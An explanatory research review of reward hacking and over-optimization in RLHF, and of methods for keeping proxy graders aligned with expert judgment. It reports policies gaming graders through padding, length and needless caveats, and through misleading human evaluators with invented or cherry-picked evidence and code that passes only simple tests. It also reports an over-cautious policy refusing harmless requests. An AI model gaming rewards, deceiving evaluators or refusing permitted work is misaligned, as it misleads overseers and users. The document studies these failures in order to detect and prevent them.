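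Sun and van der Schaar also identify reward hacking as the reason naive reward modeling fails with demonstrations. Their discriminator compares responses from the same model before and after fine-tuning. This should remove many accidental differences between the two sets of responses, but the reward can then capture only what the model has already learned from fine-tuning.

Another option is to limit the critic's inputs. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) reduce each response to eight numbers: a cheap judge model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five measures of topic, and length. They train a logistic classifier on these numbers, their squares and their products to distinguish demonstrations from the policy's responses, and retrain it as the policy changes. The classifier has only 45 parameters, and the demonstrations determine how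 much weight it gives each of the judge's scores.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, using demonstrations that GPT-5.1 wrote for adults and for children. The table shows each policy's win rate against the starting model, excluding ties, as judged by another model.

| Training | 4,000 demonstrations | 500 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | 57.9% |
| Learned reward only | 72.1% | 64.6% |
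| Fine-tuning, then learned reward | 85.8% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then the judge's scores as the reward | 73.8% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO with demonstrations as winners | 82.0% | Not tested |

This experiment comes closest to a developer's situation. Maximizing the cheap judge's scores made the fine-tuned model worse, but learning from demonstrations how to use those scores improved it. With 500 demonstrations, the learned reward alone did better than fine-tuning. However, the demonstrations came from a model, and 500 is several times what many experts could write.

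In the same study, the classifier was good at telling expert responses from a model's, but when it was used to pick the best of 16 responses from that model, its choice beat a random one only 58% of the time. Wiliński and colleagues think the 16 responses may have been too similar for selection to help much. But reinforcement learning depends on ranking a model's own responses, which is a different task from recognizing an expert's.

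They also acknowledge that using a small set of features does not prevent over-optimization. Its advantage is that a person can read the weights, and they found a shortcut involving length this way. A style that none of the eight numbers captures cannot affect the reward, but an invented fact that the judge misses cannot affect it either.

Most of this evidence is about final quality, not hacking. Ibarz and colleagues did track the learned reward alongside the true score, and Cai and colleagues did observe their policy's tricks directly, but a policy can improve its win rate or benchmark score while picking up new bad habits. VARL, a method by Damani and colleagues that is described by Wiliński and colleagues, targets hacking more directly. It adds a demonstration-based discriminator to an automatic checker's reward, so a policy that exploits the checker loses reward for no longer resembling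 the expert.

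## Refreshing the proxy with expert feedback during training

A reward model can go wrong even if every label it learned from was right. Suppose an expert's score for an answer rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words, then falls by one point for each further 100. The starting model writes answers of 100 to 250 words, and the expert compares pairs of them. The longer answer nearly always wins, so the reward model learns that every extra 100 words is worth a point, which is correct in that range. Training then pushes the policy to write 600-word answers, which the reward model scores at 6 and the expert would score at 0. A few comparisons of 300-word answers with 600-word ones would reveal the mistake, but another thousand comparisons of the original answers would not.

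A proxy fitted only once becomes less accurate during training, because the policy shifts toward outputs the expert never judged. To keep the proxy accurate, the expert must judge these new outputs.

### Rounds of fresh human feedback

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem early. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they trained policies for Atari games and simulated robots on a reward model that learned from comparisons of short clips. The reward model normally kept learning as new comparisons came in. When they instead collected all the comparisons at the start, the model captured only part of the true reward, and the policies did badly. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced volleys that repeated the same moves endlessly.

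Christiano and colleagues also asked for comparisons less often as training went on. The rate was inversely proportional to elapsed time, so the second million steps got as many comparisons as the next two million. This schedule gives the reward model many labels early and still leaves some for later behavior.

Language-model developers adopted the same idea. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that the teams behind Anthropic's early assistant and Meta's Llama 2 typically repeated the whole process weekly, with crowd workers comparing answers from the newest model. Meta also kept 1.5 million older open-source comparisons in its training data throughout. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that newer models supplied many more examples of very good answers, which should help a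 reward model learn finer distinctions among them. Crowd workers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained on a fixed dataset, but the workers' ratings still did not match the reward models' predictions.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how much repeated rounds of RLHF reduce over-optimization. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the expert, and the policy had 410 million parameters. Each of the four rounds collected new preferences on 1,000 instructions. Over-optimization shrank with each round but never fully disappeared, and most methods improved little after the third round. Training each new reward model on data from all rounds worked far better than training it on only the latest data.

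Updating more often can save a lot of labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 comparisons. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the best version of their method matched a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. That version also chose response pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, so not all of the saving came from fresh data. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human choices. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

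Each of these projects used thousands of comparisons. Ye and Benton asked whether fewer would be enough if the expert explained each judgment in writing.

### Stories and research plans

The experiments covered two tasks without a clear right answer. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories on short topic suggestions, with 500 prompts for training and 150 for evaluation. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. The experiment had to take about a week, and the plan had to be detailed enough to follow exactly. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from earlier cohorts of two research training programs.

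Stronger models served as the experts, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. For each output, the expert wrote a detailed critique, considered what score the output deserved, and then scored it from 0 to 100. A second copy of the model in training served as the proxy grader.

Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 gradings. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They stopped by hand when the outputs began to collapse into sameness. These gains define the full gap, and they report other methods by the *performance gap recovered*:

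$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score with the cheaper method} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score with direct expert training} - \text{starting score}}$$

Next they trained against the proxy grader, which was given the same grading instructions as the expert. The scores from the expert rose at first, then fell within a few hundred steps. They had the expert evaluate the policy every 50 to 100 steps and kept the last checkpoint before the decline. This recovered 8% of the gap (about 3 points) for stories and 39% (about 7 points) for plans. Haiku was evidently a much better judge of research plans than Qwen was of stories.

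A third baseline used the expert's feedback to improve the instructions for the writing task, without changing the model's weights. With hundreds to thousands of gradings, it recovered nothing for stories and 25% for plans.

### Rewriting the grader's prompt

The cheaper of the two protocols changes only the grader's instructions. For stories, it works as follows:

1. The current policy writes new stories, and the expert grades them.
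2. A strong model reads ten of them, along with the critiques and scores from both the expert and the cheap grader. It looks for qualities that the grader overlooks or weighs wrongly, and writes a rubric with criteria, weights and scoring instructions.
3. Twenty rubrics are written in this way. The developer compares their scores with the expert's on 800 stories and averages the best three.
4. The policy trains against those rubrics for 50 steps, with six gradings of each story averaged to reduce noise.
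5. The expert grades 100 new stories. If the average has not fallen by more than a standard deviation, training continues for another 50 steps. Otherwise the process returns to the first step.

The rubric writer focuses on relative differences between stories because this kind of reinforcement learning only compares each story with others on the same prompt. A grader that scores every story ten points too high therefore does no harm. In this experiment, the rubric writer was the same model as the expert. A human expert could write the rubric by hand, though not everyone who can recognize a good story can say how many points to deduct for a cliché.

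After four rounds of rubrics, Qwen recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert gradings, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training used. Nearly all of the gain came in the first round. Under later rubrics, almost every story soon scored close to the maximum, which left little for the policy to learn from.

For Haiku, three rounds also recovered about 35%, with 30 times fewer expert gradings than direct training. But the plain grader had already reached 39%, so the rubrics gave no benefit. The difference is less than one point on the expert's scale, too small to show that the rubrics did harm. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable graders may need less explicit guidance. If so, rubrics will help less with today's models, at least when the grader can already recognize good work.

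Showing the grader five complete expert gradings instead of a rubric worked worse. With some of these prompts, the grader agreed well with the expert at the start, but the policy over-optimized against it sooner. Giving each story topic its own examples worked better, recovering about 35% with around 5,000 expert gradings, but this did not help Haiku.

A rubric can also fail by leaving something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from the data company Scale, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without it preferred the starting model. The policy had improved at completeness and including required items, but its factual accuracy, conciseness and relevance had declined. A stronger grader did not solve this, because the rubric did not cover those failures. An expert reading fresh outputs can notice them, which is a good reason to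 rewrite a rubric during training.

The choice of examples also matters. Training favors the highest-scoring responses, so errors in scoring those do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* recommends building rubrics from what separates excellent responses from merely great ones, and reports much less over-optimization as a result. Ten random stories from an early policy may include no excellent ones.

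ARGO, a method OpenAI described on its alignment blog, uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write rubrics that make a judge's preferences match those of a reward model. This makes the reward model's criteria readable, so an expert could check them for mistakes, but a rubric that perfectly reproduces a biased reward model's preferences will be just as biased.

### Fine-tuning the grader

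The other protocol changes the grader's weights. The expert first grades a large batch of outputs from the starting model, and the grader learns to reproduce each full grading, including the critique and score. Then, every few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the expert grades a new batch from the current policy, the grader trains on it, and the policy resumes training from where it left off. Because these graders were more robust to over-optimization, Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for signs of it.

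| Task and setting | First batch of expert gradings | Steps between updates | Each later batch | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

For stories, the heavy setting used about 3 times fewer expert gradings than direct training, and the ultra-light setting up to 20 times fewer. For plans, the light setting used about 10 times fewer.

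For stories, the light setting used three times as much expert data as the ultra-light one, but both recovered 80%, so the amount of expert data was probably not the limit. Ye and Benton mainly blame unstable training in later rounds. They used the same reinforcement-learning settings in every experiment, and adjusting them might have helped.

The large first batch is harder to avoid. When they fine-tuned Qwen on a small number of gradings, its agreement with the expert fell before it rose, so they recommend starting with thousands. A developer who fine-tunes a grader on 100 expert critiques could easily make it worse.

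The results for plans support fine-tuning the grader more strongly than they support refreshing it. Haiku's over-optimization was more sudden, and later updates often did little to improve the grader's agreement with the expert. Much of the benefit may have come from the first batch.

### Written feedback against scores

Ye and Benton also trained a story grader on the expert's scores alone. It had as much data as the heavy setting, but the policy over-optimized against it within 200 steps of each update. Each update restored the grader's agreement with the expert, but further training soon destroyed it.

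Another version used the expert's written feedback on a story but not the scores. The grader read the feedback and then produced its own grading. The researchers discarded gradings that mentioned the feedback and trained the grader to produce the rest without seeing the feedback. With the same amount of data as the ultra-light setting, this recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as training on full gradings. Experts may therefore be able to skip the scores, which people often find hard to give consistently.

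The comparison does not prove that the critiques caused the other graders' advantage over the score-only grader. The score-only grader produced a number directly, while the others wrote out their reasoning first. Some of their advantage could come from that reasoning, whatever data they learned from. A fairer test would have all the graders reason in writing and vary only the training signal.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. Their graders compare two responses, write a critique and pick a winner. They can pick the right winner for a bad reason, since a guess is right half the time. The researchers compared the graders' critiques with human ones and found that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with flawed reasons, as did 44% of those from a specialized 7-billion-parameter grader. Training that rewards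 only the choice also reinforces the bad reasons.

They therefore gave a bonus when a correct choice came with the right reasons:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{wrong choice} \\ 1 & \text{right choice, poor match with the human critique} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{right choice, good match} \end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the bonus, and another model judges whether the main arguments match. Only a correct choice can earn the bonus, and accuracy fell when Wang and colleagues removed that condition.

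With a 7-billion-parameter grader, the bonus raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper gives the second figure as 64.8%, but its seven listed scores average 63.4%.) The effect on policies was larger. After 100 training steps, the policy that used the critique-trained grader won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, according to four model judges, and it wrote shorter answers. So written feedback helps even when both graders reason in writing, but 100 steps are too few to show whether it prevents the kind of collapse that Ye and Benton saw with scores.

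The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), however, reports that in a dataset with choices, scores and comments for the same responses, the individual choices already contained most of the information needed to recover the overall preference, and scores and comments added only a little. This is unsurprising because the overall preference is itself a summary of choices. The survey finds comments more useful for targeted improvement, such as locating a faulty step. Correcting a reward-hacking policy requires this kind of feedback, because the expert has to identify a particular new behavior.

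### Starting again after over-optimization

Ye and Benton found over-optimization hard to reverse. After the expert graded the new stories and the grader received a new prompt, the grader still generally agreed with the expert less than the first grader had on the starting model's stories. Training against the new prompt sometimes lowered the expert's score further.

One likely reason is that the policy learns from differences between the scores of the eight stories it writes for each prompt. Suppose it has learned to end every story with a moral, and a corrected grader now takes off 20 points for that. All eight scores fall by 20 points, and so does their average, so the advantages stay the same. The policy cannot learn to drop the habit until it happens to write a story without a moral.

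Restarting from the original policy avoids this. Ye and Benton took fine-tuned graders from successive rounds of the story experiment and trained new policies against them from scratch. The graders from the second and third rounds recovered the full gap, but the first-round grader, which had seen only the starting model's stories, did not. All three agreed with the expert about equally well on stories close to the starting model's, but the later graders stayed accurate for longer as training continued. This is the study's clearest evidence that feedback on later outputs makes a grader more robust.

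Wolf and colleagues likewise found that restarting each round from the original policy was reliable, while policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimization. Restarting takes computing time but preserves the expert's work, since the updated grader keeps what it has learned. The grader still needs checking, because a new policy can find loopholes that the old one did not, as happened in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments.

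### What "fewer" means in hours

The reduction in expert grading is large only compared with direct training, which nobody would attempt with human experts. If a careful critique of a 1,000-word story takes 15 minutes, the rubric protocol's 3,000 gradings would take 750 hours. The ultra-light setting used roughly 7,500 gradings, one twentieth as many as direct training, which would take about 1,900 hours, or a year of full-time work.

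The rubric protocol used most of its gradings to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimization, and each rubric drew on only ten. A developer with 100 expert critiques could therefore write a rubric but could not test twenty rubrics on 800 outputs. Qwen wrote 64 stories per training step, so checking for over-optimization with 100 gradings every 50 steps still covered only about 3% of the stories.

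The study also has limits that a larger budget would not remove. Opus both supplied the feedback and judged the final stories, so recovering the whole gap means scoring as well with Opus as direct training did. A policy can learn to exploit a model judge of any size, and some of the 39-point gain may reflect that. Human experts would write shorter critiques and disagree with one another more. The study covered only two tasks, with one or two training runs per method, and over-optimization began at quite different points in runs that differed only in their random seed. The contrast between 8% and 80% for stories is too large to be explained by this variation. Smaller differences, such as the one between rubrics and the plain grader for Haiku, are much less certain.

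### Stretching a limited set of critiques

If the expert can write only a limited number of critiques, a model could learn from them how to judge a grader's reasons on other examples. Wang and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether a grader's reasons would match a human's, then used it to award the bonus on pairs that had only a preference label. This worked nearly as well as having human critiques for every pair, at least on data similar to the training data.

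The second model also lost accuracy steadily when it was trained once and then frozen, because the grader kept learning to write different critiques. Updating it at every step, using the pairs with human critiques, kept it accurate. These updates needed no new human work, because the old human critiques could be compared with each new critique the grader wrote. An expert's score for one story, by contrast, is little help in judging the next story the policy writes.

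Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, kept more of what the critiques contain. Their system learns from human critiques to write a separate rubric for each pair of responses, listing the points a good critique should cover. A checker then marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the grader's critique. With $m$ matched points, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the critique scores

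$$\frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

A critique with three points matched, one missing and one incorrect scores 6/9, or 0.67. An incorrect point lowers the score more than a missing one, so guessing does not help the grader's score.

They used 12,000 pairs with human critiques and 48,000 with only labels. The rubric writer trained first on the critiques, then alongside the grader. The table shows the average score of a 12-billion-parameter grader on seven benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

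| How the grader was trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| Preference labels only | 67.4% |
| Critique-based rewards only on pairs with human critiques | 67.4% |
| Rubrics for all pairs, rubric writer frozen after learning from critiques | 66.7% |
| Rubrics for all pairs, rubric writer updated throughout | 70.3% |

The frozen rubric writer did slightly worse than no rubrics. That difference may be chance, but updating the rubric writer clearly mattered. Using critiques only where they existed also gave no benefit, and Wang and colleagues found that it was harmful in their system. A developer who adds expert critiques to part of a dataset should therefore not assume that the rest can do without them.

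Policies trained with the full grader also scored 2 to 3 points higher on three benchmarks than those trained with the label-only grader. Li and colleagues report gains from smaller sets of critiques too, but the smallest set had 3,000.

### Critiques that train the policy directly

The policy can also learn directly from critiques. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the policy answers a question, receives a critique, and revises its answer. It then learns to produce the revised answer from the original question alone, since users will not supply a critique.

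Song and colleagues measure each revision's reward against the average reward of the first attempts. Suppose two of eight first attempts are right, and all eight are right after revision. Each revision then has an advantage of 0.75, and the policy keeps learning until it gets the answer right without help. If each revision were measured against the average revision, its advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing from the successful revisions.

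On a logic puzzle about who is lying, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 80% with this method and 37% with ordinary reinforcement learning. A variant that trains the policy to predict the critique reached 88%. Replacing the critiques with a statement that the answer was right or wrong gave worse results overall, so the content of the critiques mattered. For stories, the average score out of 10 rose from 6.8 with ordinary training to 8.8. On a broader writing test with a different judge, it rose only from 5.9 to 6.7. The gain may be smaller because the tasks were more varied or because of over-optimization, which the study did not measure.

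The critic in these experiments was a 235-billion-parameter model that could comment on as many first attempts as necessary. It was therefore also a proxy, and its blind spots would carry over into the revisions. A human expert could not comment on that many attempts, but could correct the critic with the same methods used to correct any other grader.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) tracks what happens as feedback accumulates from almost nothing. Its method updates a rubric as simulated users comment on an agent's work, with one piece of feedback per task. The agent's score on separate tasks started at 21.3 and was still only 21.9 after 100 pieces of feedback, but rose to 28.1 after 200 and 32.6 after 300.

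## Checking whether the proxy still agrees with the expert

The proxy reward rises during training whether the policy is improving or exploiting the proxy. To tell which, the developer has to use some expert labels for measurement. The most useful measurement is the average score the expert would give the current policy's outputs.

### Correcting the proxy's average

Suppose the proxy scores 50,000 of the current policy's outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.80. The expert scores another 200. On those 200, the proxy averages 0.82 and the expert 0.66, so the proxy's scores are too high by 0.16 on average. Subtracting that from 0.80 gives a corrected estimate of 0.64.

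Survey statisticians have long corrected averages this way. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to many other quantities. For an average, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \; - \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(f(x_j) - y_j\big)$$

where $f$ is the proxy's score, $y$ is the expert's, $N$ is the number of outputs with only a proxy score, and $n$ is the number with both. However bad the proxy is, the estimate is right on average, because the proxy's systematic error appears in both terms and cancels. The standard error is

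$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-y}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

The second term is negligible when $N$ is 50,000. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.20, the corrected estimate has an error of 0.20/√200, or about 0.014. Using only the expert's 200 scores, with a standard deviation of 0.35, would give an error of about 0.025. The expert would have to provide about 600 scores to match the corrected estimate without the proxy.

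How many human labels the correction saves depends on how accurate the predictions are. To show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 human labels with the correction and 449 without it. For a question about gene expression, they needed 764 and 900.

### Which outputs the expert should score

The 200 outputs have to come from the current policy. If the developer reused 200 expert scores of the starting model's outputs, which the proxy overrated by only 0.02, the corrected estimate would be 0.78 instead of 0.64. The error margin would be just as narrow, because it covers only random error.

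In principle, the developer could reweight the old outputs by how much more often the new policy produces them, and Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version of the method for this. But reweighting can't help if the old sample doesn't contain the new exploit. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found that reweighted estimates failed even when, by a standard diagnostic, over 90% of the sample was still effectively usable.

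The outputs should also be a random sample. If the developer picks suspicious-looking ones, the correction will be too large. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most uses of the method in AI evaluation assume that earlier answers don't affect which items people label next. The paper develops a version for rankings where earlier answers do affect that choice.

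Finally, the proxy must not have been trained on the same 200 labels. If it had, it would fit them better than it fits new outputs, and the correction would be too small. A developer with few expert labels should use them for this measurement first and train on them afterward.

Detecting that a proxy has gone wrong takes fewer labels than measuring the expert's average precisely. With 20 labels, the error on the proxy's overrating is about 0.045, small enough to distinguish an overrating of 0.16 from the starting model's 0.02.

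### How many labels the correction saves

If the proxy's scores barely track the expert's, the correction adds more noise than it removes. The usual remedy is to take a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the expert-only estimate. With the best weight and unlimited proxy scores, each expert label is worth

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

labels, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. A correlation of 0.71 doubles the value of each label.

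Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such methods can at most halve the number of expert labels needed when scores are pass or fail and the judge is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates. In their experiments, larger savings appeared only when leading models judged much weaker ones. A developer whose grader is a copy of the policy should therefore expect 100 expert labels to give at most the precision that 200 would give alone, so the threefold saving in the example above is optimistic.

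They also showed that a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a judge is unbiased. A judge that agrees with the expert on 85% of outputs can overrate the policy by 15 points if all its mistakes favor the policy, and reward hacking produces this kind of one-sided error.

Landesberg and Narayan used a small sample of expensive judgments to learn to predict them from cheap judge scores, then tested the predictions separately for each policy. On 4,961 prompts and five policies, with expensive judgments for 5% of the outputs, they ranked pairs of policies correctly 99% of the time at a fourteenth of the cost. Confidence intervals computed from the raw judge scores never contained the true value. One policy, which was designed to be adversarial, failed the test. A developer would want a policy that had learned to hack the judge to fail it too.

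*Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbots only 68% of the time. If both split their choices evenly, their correlation is about 0.37, and adding the model's predictions to 100 human labels would give only about as precise an estimate as 116 human labels alone. The paper uses a classifier to predict which comparisons the model and the humans will agree on, so that researchers can filter out the less reliable predictions.

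### Using the correction in training

The same correction works on a training loss. In the earlier example, pooling 100 expert labels with 9,900 proxy labels gave a preference for A of 0.207. Suppose the proxy raters also judge the expert's 100 pairs and prefer A in 20 of them. The corrected preference is 0.20 + (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.90, which matches the expert's. This removes the proxy's bias, but the standard error is about 0.05, compared with 0.03 for the expert's labels alone, because the proxy labels carry no useful information about this comparison.

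*Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) applies a related correction to image generators, using many synthetic preference labels and few human ones. The method improved on training with the synthetic labels alone, especially when those labels differed most from human preferences, and was competitive with DPO on human labels throughout.

*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) splits the true objective in the same way, into predicted gain plus prediction bias. Its system periodically tests some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and adds the real results to the predictor's records. This improves the predictor on the kinds of proposals that training favors most. But the developer can't use those results to correct the overall average, because the highest-rated proposals are also the most likely to be overrated.

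### Advantage correlation

The corrected average measures how good the policy is now, but the developer also wants to know whether training it further will help. Training on a proxy assumes that raising the average proxy reward also raises the average true reward (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026). Ye and Benton derived a test of that assumption.

The expert's average score for a policy $\pi$ is

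$$J_{\text{exp}} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R_{\text{exp}}(x,y)$$

A small training step raises or lowers the probability of each response roughly in proportion to its proxy advantage, so $\Delta\pi \approx \eta\, \pi\, A_{\text{pr}}$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Substituting this into the first formula gives a change of $\eta\, \mathbb{E}[A_{\text{pr}} R_{\text{exp}}]$. Since the proxy advantages for each prompt average zero, subtracting the expert's average score for that prompt makes no difference, and

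$$\Delta J_{\text{exp}} \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\big[A_{\text{pr}}\, A_{\text{exp}}\big]$$

The expert's score should rise if responses that the proxy rates above average also tend to get above-average scores from the expert. The table gives an invented example with four responses to one prompt at each of two stages of training.

| Proxy advantage | Expert advantage, early | Expert advantage, late |
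|---|---|---|
| +3 | +1 | −2 |
| +1 | +2 | 0 |
| −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −3 | −3 | +1 |
| **Average product** | **+3.5** | **−2.5** |

Early on, the proxy and the expert rank different responses highest, but training still helps because they rank the same response lowest. Later, the same proxy advantages push the policy in the wrong direction.

For each prompt, Ye and Benton divide the average product by the spread of the two sets of advantages to get a correlation, then average the correlations over prompts. They prefer this to correlating raw scores across all prompts, which can mislead. If the proxy and the expert both give high scores to stories on easy topics, their raw scores will correlate even when they disagree about which story on a topic is best. Only the ranking of stories within a topic affects training.

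### How well the correlation predicted training

In Ye and Benton's experiments, rubrics with a higher correlation at the start usually led to better policies. The comparison worked only between graders built in similar ways, not between rubrics and prompts containing full example gradings. The correlation also fell during training, and it fell faster with graders that were easier to over-optimize against.

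In later rounds of the rubric experiment, the expert's score sometimes fell even though the correlation was positive. One possible reason is that the correlation is divided by the spread of the scores, so a prompt where the expert's scores vary widely counts no more than any other. Suppose nine prompts each have a correlation of +0.5 and an expert spread of 1, while a tenth has a correlation of −0.9 and an expert spread of 10. If the proxy's spread is 1 throughout, the average correlation is +0.36. But multiplying each correlation by the two spreads and adding the results gives 4.5 − 9, or −4.5, so the expert's average should fall. The average of these products is therefore worth computing as well as the correlation.

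The derivation also holds only for small steps. It treats each response separately, but training a neural network on one response changes the probabilities of many others. A correlation measured now also doesn't cover outputs that the policy starts producing later.

The main obstacle for a small budget is noise. Ye and Benton found that a clean measurement takes on the order of 1,000 expert gradings. With 100, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.1, as large as the typical difference between their candidate rubrics. A hundred gradings can therefore be enough to detect that a proxy has become useless, but not to tell which of two decent proxies is better.

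### Finding out what the policy has learned to value

Neither measurement identifies the bad habit. *IR³* tries to identify it by applying inverse reinforcement learning to the trained policy instead of an expert, using only responses from the model before and after training.

For each prompt, the researchers take one response from the trained policy and four from the starting model. A new reward model learns to pick out the trained policy's response, and the probability that it picks response $i$ is

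$$\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

The best possible $R$ for a response is the logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. If training raised the share of bulleted answers from 20% to 60%, bulleted answers get ln 3 and the rest get ln 0.5, a gap of 1.79. The recovered reward therefore reflects whatever training has encouraged, whether good or bad.

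The next step is to break that reward into readable parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Here it rewrites the activations of the layer just before the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of those activations, so each feature adds or subtracts a definite number of points.

The researchers need examples of hacked responses to find the features responsible for hacking. They flag a feature if its average contribution on those examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. Suppose a feature for needless caveats usually adds 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on hacked responses. That is three standard deviations above usual, so they flag it. They would not flag a relevance feature that adds 1.4 points to every response,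 because it adds no more to hacked responses than to others.

### Results and assumptions of IR³

The researchers tested the first step on Llama-2-7B policies trained with five known reward models. The recovered rewards had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the originals. The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in its results 0.89 is the maximum. New policies trained on the recovered rewards won 46% to 49% of comparisons with the original policies, so these rewards encouraged much the same behavior.

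In a policy with length bias, the method flagged 22 features for wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. When a hacked response was paired with a clean one, the hacking score based on the flagged features was higher for the hacked response 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the type of hacking. The proxy reward identified the hacked response 68% to 72% of the time, and simple rules such as measuring length did so 58% to 79% of the time.

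The researchers then retrained the policies in several ways. The table's first two results columns come from a test in which a second reward model supplied the true reward, and the last column comes from a policy that had become too cautious.

| Training | True reward | Proxy reward minus true reward | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original hacked policy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| Best competing method | 3.95 | 1.08 | 14.5% |
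| Flagged features removed from the reward | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Flagged features penalized | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the policy's own clean responses | 4.12 | 0.71 | 11.5% |

The last method is the simplest. It samples several responses to each prompt, keeps the one with the best reward after the penalty, and fine-tunes on the kept responses that show little sign of hacking. It achieved about 80% of the best method's gains with half the compute.

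The method assumes that someone already knows what the hacking looks like, and the tests covered known types. It also works only after training has finished. It needs roughly 100 to 500 hacked examples of each type, but if a tenth of the 200 outputs in the averaging example were hacks, the expert would have found only 20. With so few, it is probably better to have the expert read the outputs on which the proxy's score most exceeds the expert's and describe what those outputs have in common.

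### When the expert is fooled too

These checks all treat the expert's verdict as correct, but a policy may learn to persuade both reward models and people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer, and people had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and people had ten minutes to test it. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience. Other people supplied the correct verdicts after longer checks.

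After reinforcement learning, evaluators approved more outputs, but correctness hardly changed. The last two columns count wrong outputs on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
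| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reading models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests people tend to write. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's activations, which had been almost perfect at finding deliberately planted flaws in code but did no better than chance here.

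Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions had no determinable answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all. Because the policy had no way to find the correct answer, it could improve only by sounding more convincing, and in their reruns it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

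Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, a newer policy model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the hacking disappeared. When they kept the new model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but there was still no hacking by their definition. The original result may therefore also depend on the older model. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings, although they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

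The original team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique. They argued that many companies also shorten inputs, and said they had withheld the passage from the reward model because hurried people can't check long documents either.

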